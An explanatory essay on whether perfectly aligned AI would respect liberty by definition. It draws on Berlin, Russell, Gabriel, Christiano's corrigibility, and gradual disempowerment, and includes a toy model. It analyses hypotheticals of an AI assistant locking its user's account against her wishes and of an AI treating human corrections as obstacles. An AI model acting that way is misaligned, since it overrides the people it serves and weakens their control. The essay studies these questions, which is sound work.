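# Does perfect alignment dissolve worries about liberty by definition?

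## What is the argument that an aligned AI would respect freedom automatically?

The argument from definition is that a perfectly aligned artificial intelligence (AI) must respect human freedom, because freedom is one of the human values it acts on. It is a reply to the fear that AI systems more capable than any person, once they run banks, hospitals and police forces, will keep people safe and comfortable but leave them little say over their own lives. Defenders answer that such systems would be badly aligned. If people care about running their own lives, an AI that took this away would have failed to do what people value, and the solution would be better alignment. Whether this answer works depends on which of several meanings "aligned" and "freedom" are given.

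### Alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want or value. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, divide the problem into how to align AI systems with human values and how to guarantee that the technology stays under human control. The argument from definition draws on the first part.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the difficulty using a request for coffee in *Human Compatible* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name. Someone who asks a friend to fetch coffee does not mean "at all costs", and the friend knows not to kill anyone, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a machine pursues only the objective its designers give it, so it gives no weight to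 anything they left out. He proposes that the machine treat the request as a small part of the person's much larger set of preferences, which it should help satisfy while knowing them only in part.

Perfect alignment is the assumed case in which an AI knows its alignment target and acts on it without error. Writers on AI disagree about what the target should be. It might be a user's instructions, the intentions behind them, people's present preferences, their idealized preferences (what they would want with more knowledge, better reasoning and time to reflect), their interests, or their values. The choice matters for liberty, because an AI perfectly aligned with a tyrant's instructions will help him oppress people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists harmful instructions alongside badly specified goals as reasons why an AI agent might pursue dangerous objectives. The argument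 from definition therefore takes human values as the target, and these have to include the values of the people whose freedom is at stake. Aligning an AI with so many people's values is difficult in itself, and Gabriel and Ghazavi note that most technical work on alignment deals with one person and one machine.

### Three conceptions of liberty

Political philosophers mostly use "liberty" and "freedom" interchangeably, but they disagree about what the words refer to. An example illustrates the disagreement. Ruth has an AI assistant that manages her bank account, and she tells it to move her savings to a betting site. The assistant correctly predicts that she will lose the money. It can make the transfer, or it can refuse and lock the account so she cannot make the transfer herself.

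Negative liberty, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), is the area within which a person can act unobstructed by other people. If the assistant locks the account, Ruth is less free in this sense, however foolish the bet. If it makes the transfer, with or without a warning, she is as free as before. Her freedom does not depend on what she actually wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) gives the example of a perfectly contented slave, who can satisfy every desire she has but whom most people would still call unfree. Theorists of negative liberty therefore tend to define it as not being prevented from doing whatever one *might* want to do. Berlin counted only interference by humans, since a person who cannot jump ten feet into the air is merely unable to and has not been coerced.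 An AI's refusal fits Berlin's definition if the AI counts as another agent, or if the refusal traces back to the people who built the system and put it in charge of the account.

Positive liberty is governing oneself. Berlin traced it to the wish to be one's own master. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody stops a driver from going where she likes, but her addiction drives her to a tobacconist, and she will miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. Ruth may be in the same position. On one influential account, a person is positively free when she can act on her second-order desires, which are her desires about which desires to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* applies this account to an addicted gambler. If Ruth wishes she had no urge to bet, an assistant that locks her account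 might seem to make her freer.

Berlin thought this reasoning dangerous. He allowed that it may sometimes be right to coerce a person for her own good, but he rejected the further claim that she is not really coerced because her "real" self has chosen what her actual self is fighting against. A ruler who accepts that claim can ignore what people say they want and call the result their freedom. Some later defenders of positive liberty avoid this danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman makes positive liberty depend on how a person came to have her desires, not on what they are. If Ruth weighed the bet rationally against other options she had, then she is positively free in wanting it, and force could not make her freer.

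Republican liberty, or non-domination, means that no one else has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty. Republicans such as Philip Pettit doubt that this deserves to be called freedom, and their stock example is a master who has every right to whip his slaves but happens to leave them alone. On this view, Ruth isn't free if the assistant could have refused her transfer at its own discretion and she had no way to overrule it. Even though it made the transfer, she needed its permission to spend her own money.

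But a refusal need not dominate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob answers to Andrea for what he does with the keys, so his power over her is not arbitrary. If Ruth had set up the lock on her account in the same way, the assistant could refuse her tonight without reducing her republican liberty. Philosophers still dispute whether republican liberty is a separate conception or only negative liberty with better security. Either way, it changes the verdict on Ruth's assistant, because it depends on who controls the assistant and not just on what the assistant does tonight.

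### The steps of the argument

With these meanings in hand, the argument from definition runs as follows.

1. A perfectly aligned AI does what human values require.
2. People value freedom.
3. Therefore a perfectly aligned AI respects freedom.

The first premise is true by definition if alignment means alignment with human values. It doesn't imply that anyone can build such a system. The conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that if people value something, their values require an AI to respect it.

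Whether people value freedom is an empirical question, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that they do. Berlin remarked that almost every moralist in history has praised freedom. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, found freedom or autonomy in many of them. Some guidelines referred to positive freedom, such as self-determination through democratic means, and others to negative freedom, such as freedom from manipulation or surveillance. Researchers also include freedom in their tests of AI systems. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which measures the alignment of language models (AI systems that produce text), uses statements labelled "liberty", including one that people should be able to leave a community that no longer reflects their values. Developers have even trained models to state the argument's conclusion. In *Specific versus General Principles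 for Constitutional AI* (2023), one model was asked what it would mean for it to be truly free, and it answered that "human freedom and autonomy are paramount" and that AI systems must respect and protect them. That answer is weak evidence of what the same model would do if it controlled someone's bank account.

After his remark about the moralists, Berlin complained that the meaning of "freedom" is so porous that it can bear almost any interpretation. He thought that negative liberty, in its developed form, was scarcely older than the Renaissance and had seldom been a rallying cry for most people. So the premise is secure if it means that most people favour something they call freedom, but less secure if it means that most people want others to leave them alone.

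The argument appeals partly because many imagined AI tyrannies look like failures of alignment. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview with Russell, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised what Russell calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that "everything" included his food and his daughter. If an AI locked people indoors to keep them healthy, its designers would have made the same mistake by asking for health and forgetting to ask for liberty. A system aligned with everything people value would not have confined them.

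Defenders can strengthen the argument by asking whether people would object to any given loss of liberty that an AI might cause. If they would, their objection is evidence that the AI has acted against what they value, so the AI is misaligned and the case does not count against perfect alignment. If they would not, defenders see nothing to worry about. This version of the argument does not need freedom to be absolute. The liberals Berlin discusses prized liberty, but they all wanted the law to restrict it, because "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", and few people object to laws against assault.

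No story about a perfectly aligned despot can refute this version, because its defenders will always reply that the despot was not aligned. But the argument also gives Ruth no way to tell whether her own assistant is aligned. Similarly, a perfectly just court never convicts an innocent person, but that doesn't comfort a defendant who doesn't know what sort of court she is in. The argument also assumes that there is no problem if no one objects. A theorist of negative liberty would not accept this, because a contented slave doesn't object but is still unfree.

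### Russell's statement of it, and his worry

Russell came close to the argument from definition in the 2020 interview. He proposes three principles for designing AI: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. People ask him whether such machines would eliminate human autonomy. "But of course, no," he told Wiblin, saying that a properly designed machine "would only intervene to the extent that human autonomy is preserved". He said it would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces and lets the child work it out.

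Russell derived this from the principle that the machine serves human preferences, and from the claim that people in the long run do not want to be enfeebled or to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own abilities. This is the argument from definition with autonomy in place of freedom, and it depends heavily on the phrase "in the long run". The child wants his laces tied now, but Russell's machine refuses for the sake of something he will want later, or would want if he thought further ahead. It therefore protects something closer to positive liberty than to negative liberty. Elsewhere in the interview, Russell said that it is important to distinguish what people do from what they prefer, and that AI systems could help people notice the difference.

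Wiblin found the shoelace image "interestingly patronizing". Russell agreed that the metaphor was wrong, because people are not the children of the machines and are supposed to be in charge of them. He said he knew of no relationship in nature or human society that would be a better model, and that people would have to work this one out from scratch.

The example also involves less interference than Ruth's. When a parent stops tying a child's laces, the child can still tie them, even if badly. An assistant that won't place Ruth's bet but leaves her free to place it herself is likewise only withholding help. But once her money moves only through the assistant, its refusal prevents her from betting. Russell's reassurance is therefore most convincing where people can still manage without AI. Refusals will prevent people from acting more often as more of life runs through AI systems.

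Russell's own worry in the same interview was that people may lose the ability to manage. He estimated that human beings have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to. Once machines do the work, that reason to learn disappears, and he thought the habit of learning might then decay very rapidly unless people take steps to prevent it. He pointed to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and hardly anyone does anything with a purpose, and called such a future a disaster, alongside nuclear war and climate change. Wiblin objected that people learn plenty of things out of curiosity, and that AI systems might become very good at teaching them. Russell replied that curiosity is a product of culture and could disappear along with the culture that sustains it. To show how far people can adapt, he cited Kazuo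 Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, whose characters grow up as a supply of spare organs and accept it. He said he had no solution.

Russell's worry about enfeeblement is hard to reconcile with the argument that a properly designed machine preserves autonomy. If that argument is right, enfeeblement should be a symptom of bad design, but Russell treats it as a problem for culture and education that good engineering would not solve by itself. One reason may be that the argument depends on people continuing to value their autonomy, and people who have adapted to being looked after might stop. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin raised the related concern that people who never have to learn anything may not be sharp or informed enough to work out what they want the machines to do.

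### Where the inference may fail

Even if every system is perfectly aligned with human values, three doubts about the argument remain. The first is whether people who value freedom put it first. If they don't, an aligned AI could lock Ruth's account because she, like most people, also values not being ruined. The second is whether "human values" means what people want now or what they would want on reflection, since Ruth may be furious about the lock tonight and grateful for it in a month. The third is whether the assistant respects her freedom simply by making the transfer, or whether it must also lack the power to refuse.

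## Is respect for freedom part of what "aligned" means?

The argument from definition assumes that a perfectly aligned AI does what human values require. Whether that is true by definition depends on what "aligned" means. On a broad definition, an AI is aligned if it brings about what is truly valuable, whatever that turns out to be. An operational definition names a target that engineers could try to hit, such as doing what the user says. If freedom is truly valuable, an AI aligned in the broad sense will respect it, but one aligned in an operational sense might not. Developers who report that a system is aligned have usually tested it against an operational target.

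### The broad definition

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, observes that the word "value" can be a placeholder for many things in discussions of alignment, and he distinguishes what people use it to mean. People who use the broad definition of alignment take it to mean the right goal, and they don't have to know what that goal is. One person may think the right goal is human flourishing and another that it is whatever humanity would want on reflection, but both can agree that an AI is aligned if it achieves the right goal.

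On this definition, the argument works if the right goal includes freedom. But Ruth still can't use the argument to tell whether her assistant is aligned, because she would first have to check whether it leaves her free.

Developers can measure whether a model follows instructions or whether people approve of its answers, but they have no test for whether it does what is truly valuable. They couldn't write one without first deciding how much freedom matters.

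### Targets that engineers could aim at

Gabriel lists six things an AI might be aligned with. They lead to different results when Ruth tells her assistant to move her savings to a betting site.

| Target | What the assistant does | Ruth's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It makes the transfer. |
| Intentions | What she means it to do | It makes the transfer, unless she meant something else, such as a small stake. |
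| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It makes the transfer if she usually bets, perhaps before she asks. |
| Idealized preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It refuses if she bets to make money, because she would know that she will lose. It may agree if she bets for the thrill. |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It probably refuses, and it may lock the account. |
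| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | It depends on the values. |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. An AI that follows instructions may follow them too literally. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that understands what people intend avoids this, but people can intend harm. Their behaviour is a poor guide too, because many different sets of preferences would explain it, and some people prefer things that harm them or restrict others. Idealising their preferences removes errors of fact and reasoning, but Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that a rational and informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else.

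Some philosophers respond that a rational person would also choose worthwhile ends. They think it is irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass, even after thinking it over. An AI with this target might likewise keep Ruth away from the betting site because gambling isn't a worthwhile end. People disagree about which ends are worthwhile, so Gabriel looks for a less contested target and considers interests. His list of what makes a life go well includes autonomy, alongside health, security, shelter and social relationships. An AI aligned with Ruth's interests would therefore give some weight to her freedom, but it might give more to her solvency.

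Most of these repairs protect people better from their own mistakes by giving the AI another reason to disregard what they say. The last target, values, can reverse this. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. If Ruth's losses hurt nobody but her, an assistant aligned with that principle would make the transfer. But Gabriel also suggests that an AI could serve everyone's interests with priority for the worst-off, embody human virtue, or maintain the bonds that hold a community together. None of these mentions liberty. A defender can choose values that include it, but then Ruth's protection depends on that choice, and another developer might choose differently.

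Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers call this intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, and Christiano deliberately leaves out its knowledge and ability. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. It can also make moral mistakes and remain aligned, since Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right.

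An intent-aligned assistant could therefore lock Ruth's account because it wrongly believes she wants it to. Perfect alignment rules out that mistake because the assistant is assumed to know what she wants. But it still protects her freedom only as far as she wants it protected, and only if she is the operator. If the bank is the operator, a perfectly aligned assistant will lock her out whenever the bank wants it to. Christiano remarks that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is an even more problematic idea than "trying". For example, Ruth wants to bet tonight, but she may also want not to be someone who bets.

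### Switching between definitions

The argument from definition misleads people when they prove it with the broad definition and then apply it to systems that are aligned in an operational sense. A safe medicine, by definition, doesn't poison people, but regulators call a medicine safe when it has passed certain trials. A medicine that has passed them could still poison someone, and a company would be making a bad mistake if it dismissed reports of poisoning because safe medicines don't poison people. It is the same mistake to expect an AI to respect freedom because a truly aligned AI would, when its developers have shown only that it tries to do what its operator wants.

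Researchers make the switch easy because they use one word for both ideas. In a postscript to his essay, Christiano says he once used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human preferences and values, and later adopted the narrower meaning. He considers a broader definition defensible, but dislikes it because it includes problems that he thinks are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. Someone who combines reassurance about freedom from writers who use the broad meaning with evidence of technical progress from writers who use the narrow one will reach a conclusion that neither group has claimed.

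The broad definition is still useful. Designers who adopt it can't excuse a loss of liberty by pointing out that the system did what its user asked. They have to count the loss as a failure, and they have a reason to look for it before release. Gabriel similarly warns that AI systems could be safe and reliable but still far from what people truly want. Defenders may add that they never meant to certify any existing system. The argument from definition is a good reply to opponents who think that people will become less free as AI becomes more aligned.

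Designers could try to close the gap by writing freedom into an operational target. Gabriel considers what principles people would choose for AI from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairly when they don't know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they would also want opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own freedom.

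That is a reason to include liberty in the target, but somebody then has to decide what liberty means. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from an online encyclopedia, discusses the suggestion that an AI should simply optimize "liberal democratic values". It raises doubts about whether people would want to be stuck with their definition of those values a million years from now, since they might later want to adjust it. The page presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity's idealized wishes agree on. Under CEV, people's freedom depends on what those wishes turn out to be, so the definition of the target doesn't guarantee it. Designers can therefore either fix a conception of freedom in advance, and perhaps fix a poor one, or leave the AI to work out what people would want, with no guarantee that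 they will be free.

### Christiano's argument that people would stay in control

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, had earlier given an argument that resembles the argument from definition but starts from an operational target. He uses "corrigible" in a wide sense, for an AI that helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and helps them "remain in effective control" of their resources. His argument goes as follows.

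1. The AI acts in accordance with people's short-term preferences.
2. These include preferences about the AI itself, such as wanting to be able to correct it or switch it off.
3. So if people want the AI to be corrigible, it will be.

An AI of this kind shuts down when its overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer prefers. Christiano writes that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible it is, then "by construction" it is mistaken about their short-term preferences.

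He also gives a reason to think such mistakes will be rare. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of its overseer to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her, or that she wants it to stop when she presses the off button, and more capable systems should predict this better. He is less confident about an AI that shares her long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to achieving them. If its idea of those values differs even slightly from hers, it may come to treat her corrections as obstacles. An AI that serves her short-term preferences, even with only a roughly accurate idea of them, can predict that she would want it to make that idea more accurate, so its errors should tend to shrink.

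This argument is better than the one from definition because it applies to a system that someone might build, and because researchers can test its claim about rare mistakes. It also addresses control, which republicans consider part of liberty. But its conclusion holds only if people want to stay in control, and control takes effort. Each month, Ruth may prefer that her assistant take over another task without asking her: first her bills, then her insurance, then her job applications. She is happy each time, so by Christiano's test the assistant has made no mistake. After ten years she may be unable to check its work or do without it, although she never chose that outcome.

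Christiano could reply that Ruth also prefers not to drift into dependence, and that a good assistant would tell her what was happening. His list of what a corrigible AI does includes helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. This reply works if Ruth cares about becoming dependent, but if she would rather not hear about it, an assistant that serves her preferences will stop mentioning it.

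A further difficulty is deciding who "people" are. One example in the discussion under Christiano's post is an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. It couldn't do this if either party could correct it at will. One suggestion there is to make the AI answer to a judiciary, but that leaves open how to set up the judiciary.

Other researchers have derived autonomy from a requirement explicitly about control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They mathematically define a variant called shutdown instructability and show that it implies that humans retain their autonomy. A definition can therefore imply a kind of freedom, but it has to require following instructions and leaving the overseer's judgement alone, which is different from requiring that someone's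 preferences be served perfectly.

### A society of well-aligned machines

Christiano's argument concerns an AI and its overseer. The outcome may differ when millions of AI systems each serve a different user. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could then lose their influence over society even if no AI ever disobeyed or plotted against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately steer their economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it may matter more that economies, states and cultures can't run without human work and thought, so anyone in charge has to keep enough people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI systems do the work and the thinking,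 that pressure on those in charge disappears, and people also become less able to steer their societies deliberately.

People can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. AI may eventually do almost any cognitive task better and more cheaply, in which case firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't.

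Suppose Ruth is an accountant whose employer buys an AI that does the accounts exactly as the employer wants. Her own AI assistant is equally loyal to her and helps her look for another job, but nobody needs an accountant. Younger people see this and don't train as accountants. Ruth may still live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, but she and everyone like her direct a shrinking share of economic activity, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

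States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work on how this dependence pushed governments to educate their populations and extend political rights. They also point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be less answerable too. It would also have less to fear from unrest if machines did the policing. People might still vote while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant.

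Ideas and customs have needed people to carry them on, so a belief that ruined its holders tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls it a great point that cultural evolution has had to keep people productive, and so alive. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, ideas could spread without doing people any good. People may welcome the change, because an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most friends. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose arts have flourished with modern tools but who have little influence in the states where they live.

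The obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the state can support them, but then they come to depend on the state for their income just as it stops relying on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby governments and advertise to the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Ruth's negative liberty might survive all this for a while, since nobody need stop her from travelling, writing or betting. She first loses her share in governing her society, which many people count as positive liberty and republicans want as a protection against domination. Her negative liberty then becomes less secure, because a government that doesn't need her would lose little by taking it away.

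Kulveit and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that any of this will happen. Rentier states exist, but a state without human workers would be new. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post to the paper, a reader asks why modern economies support so many people who don't produce anything. If only usefulness protected people, one might expect pensioners to do much worse than they do. Another reader replies that people who work care about relatives who don't. This protection is real, but it is unclear how well it would last if hardly anyone had work that others needed.

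But the scenario only has to be possible, not likely, to count against the argument from definition. The story of Ruth and her employer contains no contradiction, so every AI system could do what its user wants while people as a whole lose their influence. Intent alignment between each system and its user therefore does not guarantee freedom for everyone.

### Would aligned AI systems prevent it?

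Defenders can reply that most people would hate to lose control of their society, so AI systems that serve them would see it coming and warn them or help them stop it. One commenter on the follow-up post struggles to see how people could irreversibly lose control if researchers had solved how to align an AI with its user. Jan Kulveit, who wrote the post, often hears a similar argument from alignment researchers, that either future aligned AIs will solve the problem or humanity is doomed anyway.

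Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, grants that better thinking might really solve the problem, and admits that it is a strawman to reply that people would then be keeping control by doing exactly what the machines told them. He asks instead how anyone came to have such an AI. On the present path, he argues, companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and how they do so will shape what the systems are aligned with. The systems won't be faithful representatives of ordinary people, running in their garages. By the time superintelligent AI arrives, weaker AI will already have changed those institutions and reduced people's role in them. To assume that a superintelligent AI would serve you personally is to assume that individuals have somehow already won much of the power that states and corporations now hold.

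This is a strong answer to anyone who relies on an operational definition, because the user of the most powerful systems may not be the person who needs the warning. It is less decisive if ordinary people get their own AI systems that are nearly as capable. Even then, a warning may not be enough. Ruth's employer could learn from its AI that universal automation will end badly for everyone, including the employer. But if the employer keeps its accountants while its competitors sack theirs, it goes out of business and the automation happens anyway. An AI aligned with the employer would describe the danger honestly and might still recommend automating.

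People in that position need a way to act together. AI systems could help by making agreements between firms or countries easier to negotiate and enforce. Company owners and voters in democracies may also notice that things are going wrong and change course while they still can. That seems to me the most promising part of the defence, but it depends on institutions that still respond to people, and Kulveit expects those to weaken first. Also, clear warnings don't always lead to action, as the slow response to climate change shows.

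Defenders can use the broad definition to argue that AI systems that let this happen were never truly aligned. By that definition, Ruth's assistant and her employer's AI were both misaligned, although each did exactly what its user wanted. Neither Ruth nor her employer could have discovered the misalignment by examining their own system. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people will have to align whole social systems as well as individual machines.

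### Aligned with whom?

Suppose a single ruler owns the AI systems that run the army, the police and the tax office, and they are perfectly aligned with his intentions. Like nearly everyone, he values freedom, and the systems protect his. His subjects value freedom too, but the systems give their values no weight. Almost everyone in the country is therefore unfree, even though everyone in it values freedom.

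Aligning the machines more closely with the ruler makes his subjects less safe. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and human officials can delay an order they think is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may prefer AI systems because, if successfully controlled, these systems won't build their own power base or defy the government out of conviction.

A company or a government agency could pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers have to decide whether an assistant should consider only its user or also other people's preferences and well-being, a question that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises. A commenter in the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suspects that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about who belongs to the "we" they expect AI to be aligned with.

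Defenders will object that "human values" was always supposed to mean everyone's values. Arbital makes a moral case for this, using the example of someone who reasons that any choice of target is selfish, so he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe. Arbital replies that he would be behaving like a jerk, and that an AI which followed only his friends' wishes would be unfair to everyone else. This is a good objection to the ruler's conduct, but his AI is working as he intended, and it is aligned by Christiano's definition. So defenders have to argue that everyone's values ought to count, and somebody has to make the ruler comply.

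Counting everyone also means finding a way to combine preferences that conflict. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that people will need to agree together on principles for AI so that some don't simply impose their views on others. Gabriel thinks this would remain true even if someone became confident they had found the correct moral theory. Reasonable people would still disagree with it, and an AI built around it would impose it on them, which could become a form of domination. So an AI could threaten liberty even if its makers sincerely aimed at what is truly valuable.

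One of Gabriel's alternatives is to align AI with human rights, which people from different cultures support for different reasons. He finds wide agreement on rights against harm, such as protection from violence, and much less on rights to goods and services. He points out that human rights were designed mainly to govern how states treat individuals. Someone would therefore have to decide what these rights require of an AI, and whether Ruth may bet her savings would depend partly on that decision.

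## Could an aligned AI trade freedom for other things people value?

Suppose Ruth's assistant serves only Ruth and is aligned with her values, including freedom. Her bet hurts nobody else, so the assistant doesn't have to weigh her preferences against anyone else's. But it still has to weigh her freedom to bet against being able to pay her rent, which she also values. The argument from definition fails if an AI can respect everything she values and still decide that her rent matters more tonight than her freedom to bet.

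### Value pluralism

Isaiah Berlin thought that people would never be rid of such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* describes his view, value pluralism, which holds that there are many genuine values and that they often clash: liberty with equality or public order, mercy with justice, knowledge with happiness. In his view, people who face such a clash haven't misunderstood either value. He also thought that values have no "common currency" for fixing their worth in the abstract, and that no value always comes before the others. He rejected what he called monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

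If Berlin was right, the assistant might know Ruth's values perfectly and still not know what to do. It would know that she cares about both her liberty and her solvency, but there might be no fact about how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

Defenders can use this point to support their view. Berlin used pluralism to argue against restricting people's liberty to impose the "right" solution by force, since many cases have no single right solution. An assistant that understood this would hesitate to impose its own answer on Ruth. But Berlin didn't think that liberty should always take priority. He held that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that beyond this almost everything depends on the concrete situation.

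In a passage that Contemporary Thinkers' *Isaiah Berlin* reproduces, Berlin also says he is ready to sacrifice some or all of his own freedom to avoid glaring inequality or widespread misery. But he insists that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". If the assistant locks Ruth's account to save her home, defenders may say the lock was worth it, but they can't say it left her just as free. Berlin was also describing a sacrifice he would make willingly, whereas the assistant would be making Ruth's for her.

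### Weights, priorities and side constraints

People who value freedom may differ in how they want it to affect decisions. Suppose Ruth is about to sign a contract that gives a lender control over all her spending for five years in return for a large loan. Her assistant could block the signature.

If freedom is one weight among several, the assistant considers the freedom Ruth would lose in either case along with the money and her peace of mind, and does whatever is best overall. A large enough benefit of another kind can outweigh any loss of freedom.

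If freedom has strict priority, the assistant considers money and peace of mind only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The assistant would probably block the signature, since blocking it once would take less freedom from Ruth than five years under the lender's control.

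If freedom is a side constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the assistant must not take it away, even to preserve more of her freedom later. It can warn her about the contract, but it cannot block her signature or otherwise interfere with her choice. A strict priority would instead require the assistant to secure as much freedom as it can.

Few people would give every kind of liberty strict priority. That would rule out a speed limit that saved thousands of lives, unless the limit also left people freer overall. Treating every kind of liberty as a side constraint would rule it out too. The liberals Berlin discusses, such as John Locke and John Stuart Mill, held that the law could limit freedom, but not within a minimum area that nobody may violate. Freedom is a side constraint inside that area, but people can weigh it against other things outside it. Liberals have argued ever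 since about where the boundary lies.

The argument that perfect alignment dissolves worries about liberty by definition works only if freedom is a side constraint, or something close to one. If freedom is only one value to be weighed against others, a perfectly aligned AI will stop respecting it when something else outweighs it.

### When a weighing AI takes over

Some arithmetic shows how often that could happen. Let V(h) be the value of the outcome if Ruth, the human, makes a decision, and V(a) its value if the AI makes it. Both measure the outcome by Ruth's own values. Let c be the value to her of choosing for herself. An AI that weighs freedom against other things leaves her alone only if

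V(h) + c ≥ V(a).

Suppose that c is 10 and V(a) is 100. If Ruth wants to bet a small sum, V(h) might be 95. Her choice is then worth 105, so the assistant makes the transfer. If she wants to bet all her savings, V(h) might be 60. Her choice is then worth only 70, so the assistant locks the account. The assistant is working correctly when it does this. It gives her freedom the same value she does, but that 10 is too small to make up the difference of 40 between V(a) and V(h).

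The assistant overrides Ruth whenever V(a) − V(h) is greater than c, so it overrides her more often as its judgement improves. Suppose she has ten decisions to make this month, and her own choices would be worth 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95. The table shows how many the assistant takes over.

| Value of the AI's choice, V(a) | Overridden if choosing is a weight of 10 | Overridden under a side constraint |
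|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 80 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 110 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ruth is equally good at making decisions in every row, and she loses control of them because the AI gets better. In the last row she makes no decisions, and she is better off by her own values, since her choices would have been worth 82.5 on average, including the value of choosing.

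Defenders may object that the assistant could do better by advising Ruth. If she takes the advice, she gets the better outcome and also chooses it herself, for a total of 110. Let p be the probability that she takes it. If the assistant abides by her decision either way, the expected value is V(h) + c + p(V(a) − V(h)), which for the large bet is 70 + 40p. This reaches 100 only if p is at least 0.75. So the assistant will leave the decision to Ruth if she is likely enough to agree with it, and otherwise lock the account. This leaves people who disagree with the AI with the least protection, even though they need it most.

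Another objection is that c shouldn't stay at 10. Making one decision fewer may matter little to Ruth, but making none would be a disaster for her, so each decision should become more valuable as she has fewer left. A weighing AI would therefore leave her some decisions, but they would be the ones where its choice is hardly better than hers. These will often be trivial, so she might still control her curtains while the AI controls her career.

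Under a side constraint, the assistant may argue with Ruth about the large bet but may not lock the account. If she goes ahead, she ends up with 70 when she could have had 100. The assistant still could not lock the account if the AI's choice were worth 1,000. This will reassure someone who cares about liberty, but it is also the main objection to side constraints, because most people would be glad of an assistant that stopped them from sending their savings to a fraudster.

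### How much people value choosing

Economists have tried to measure something like c by finding out how much money people will give up to stay in control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. People may bet on themselves because they are confident, so participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

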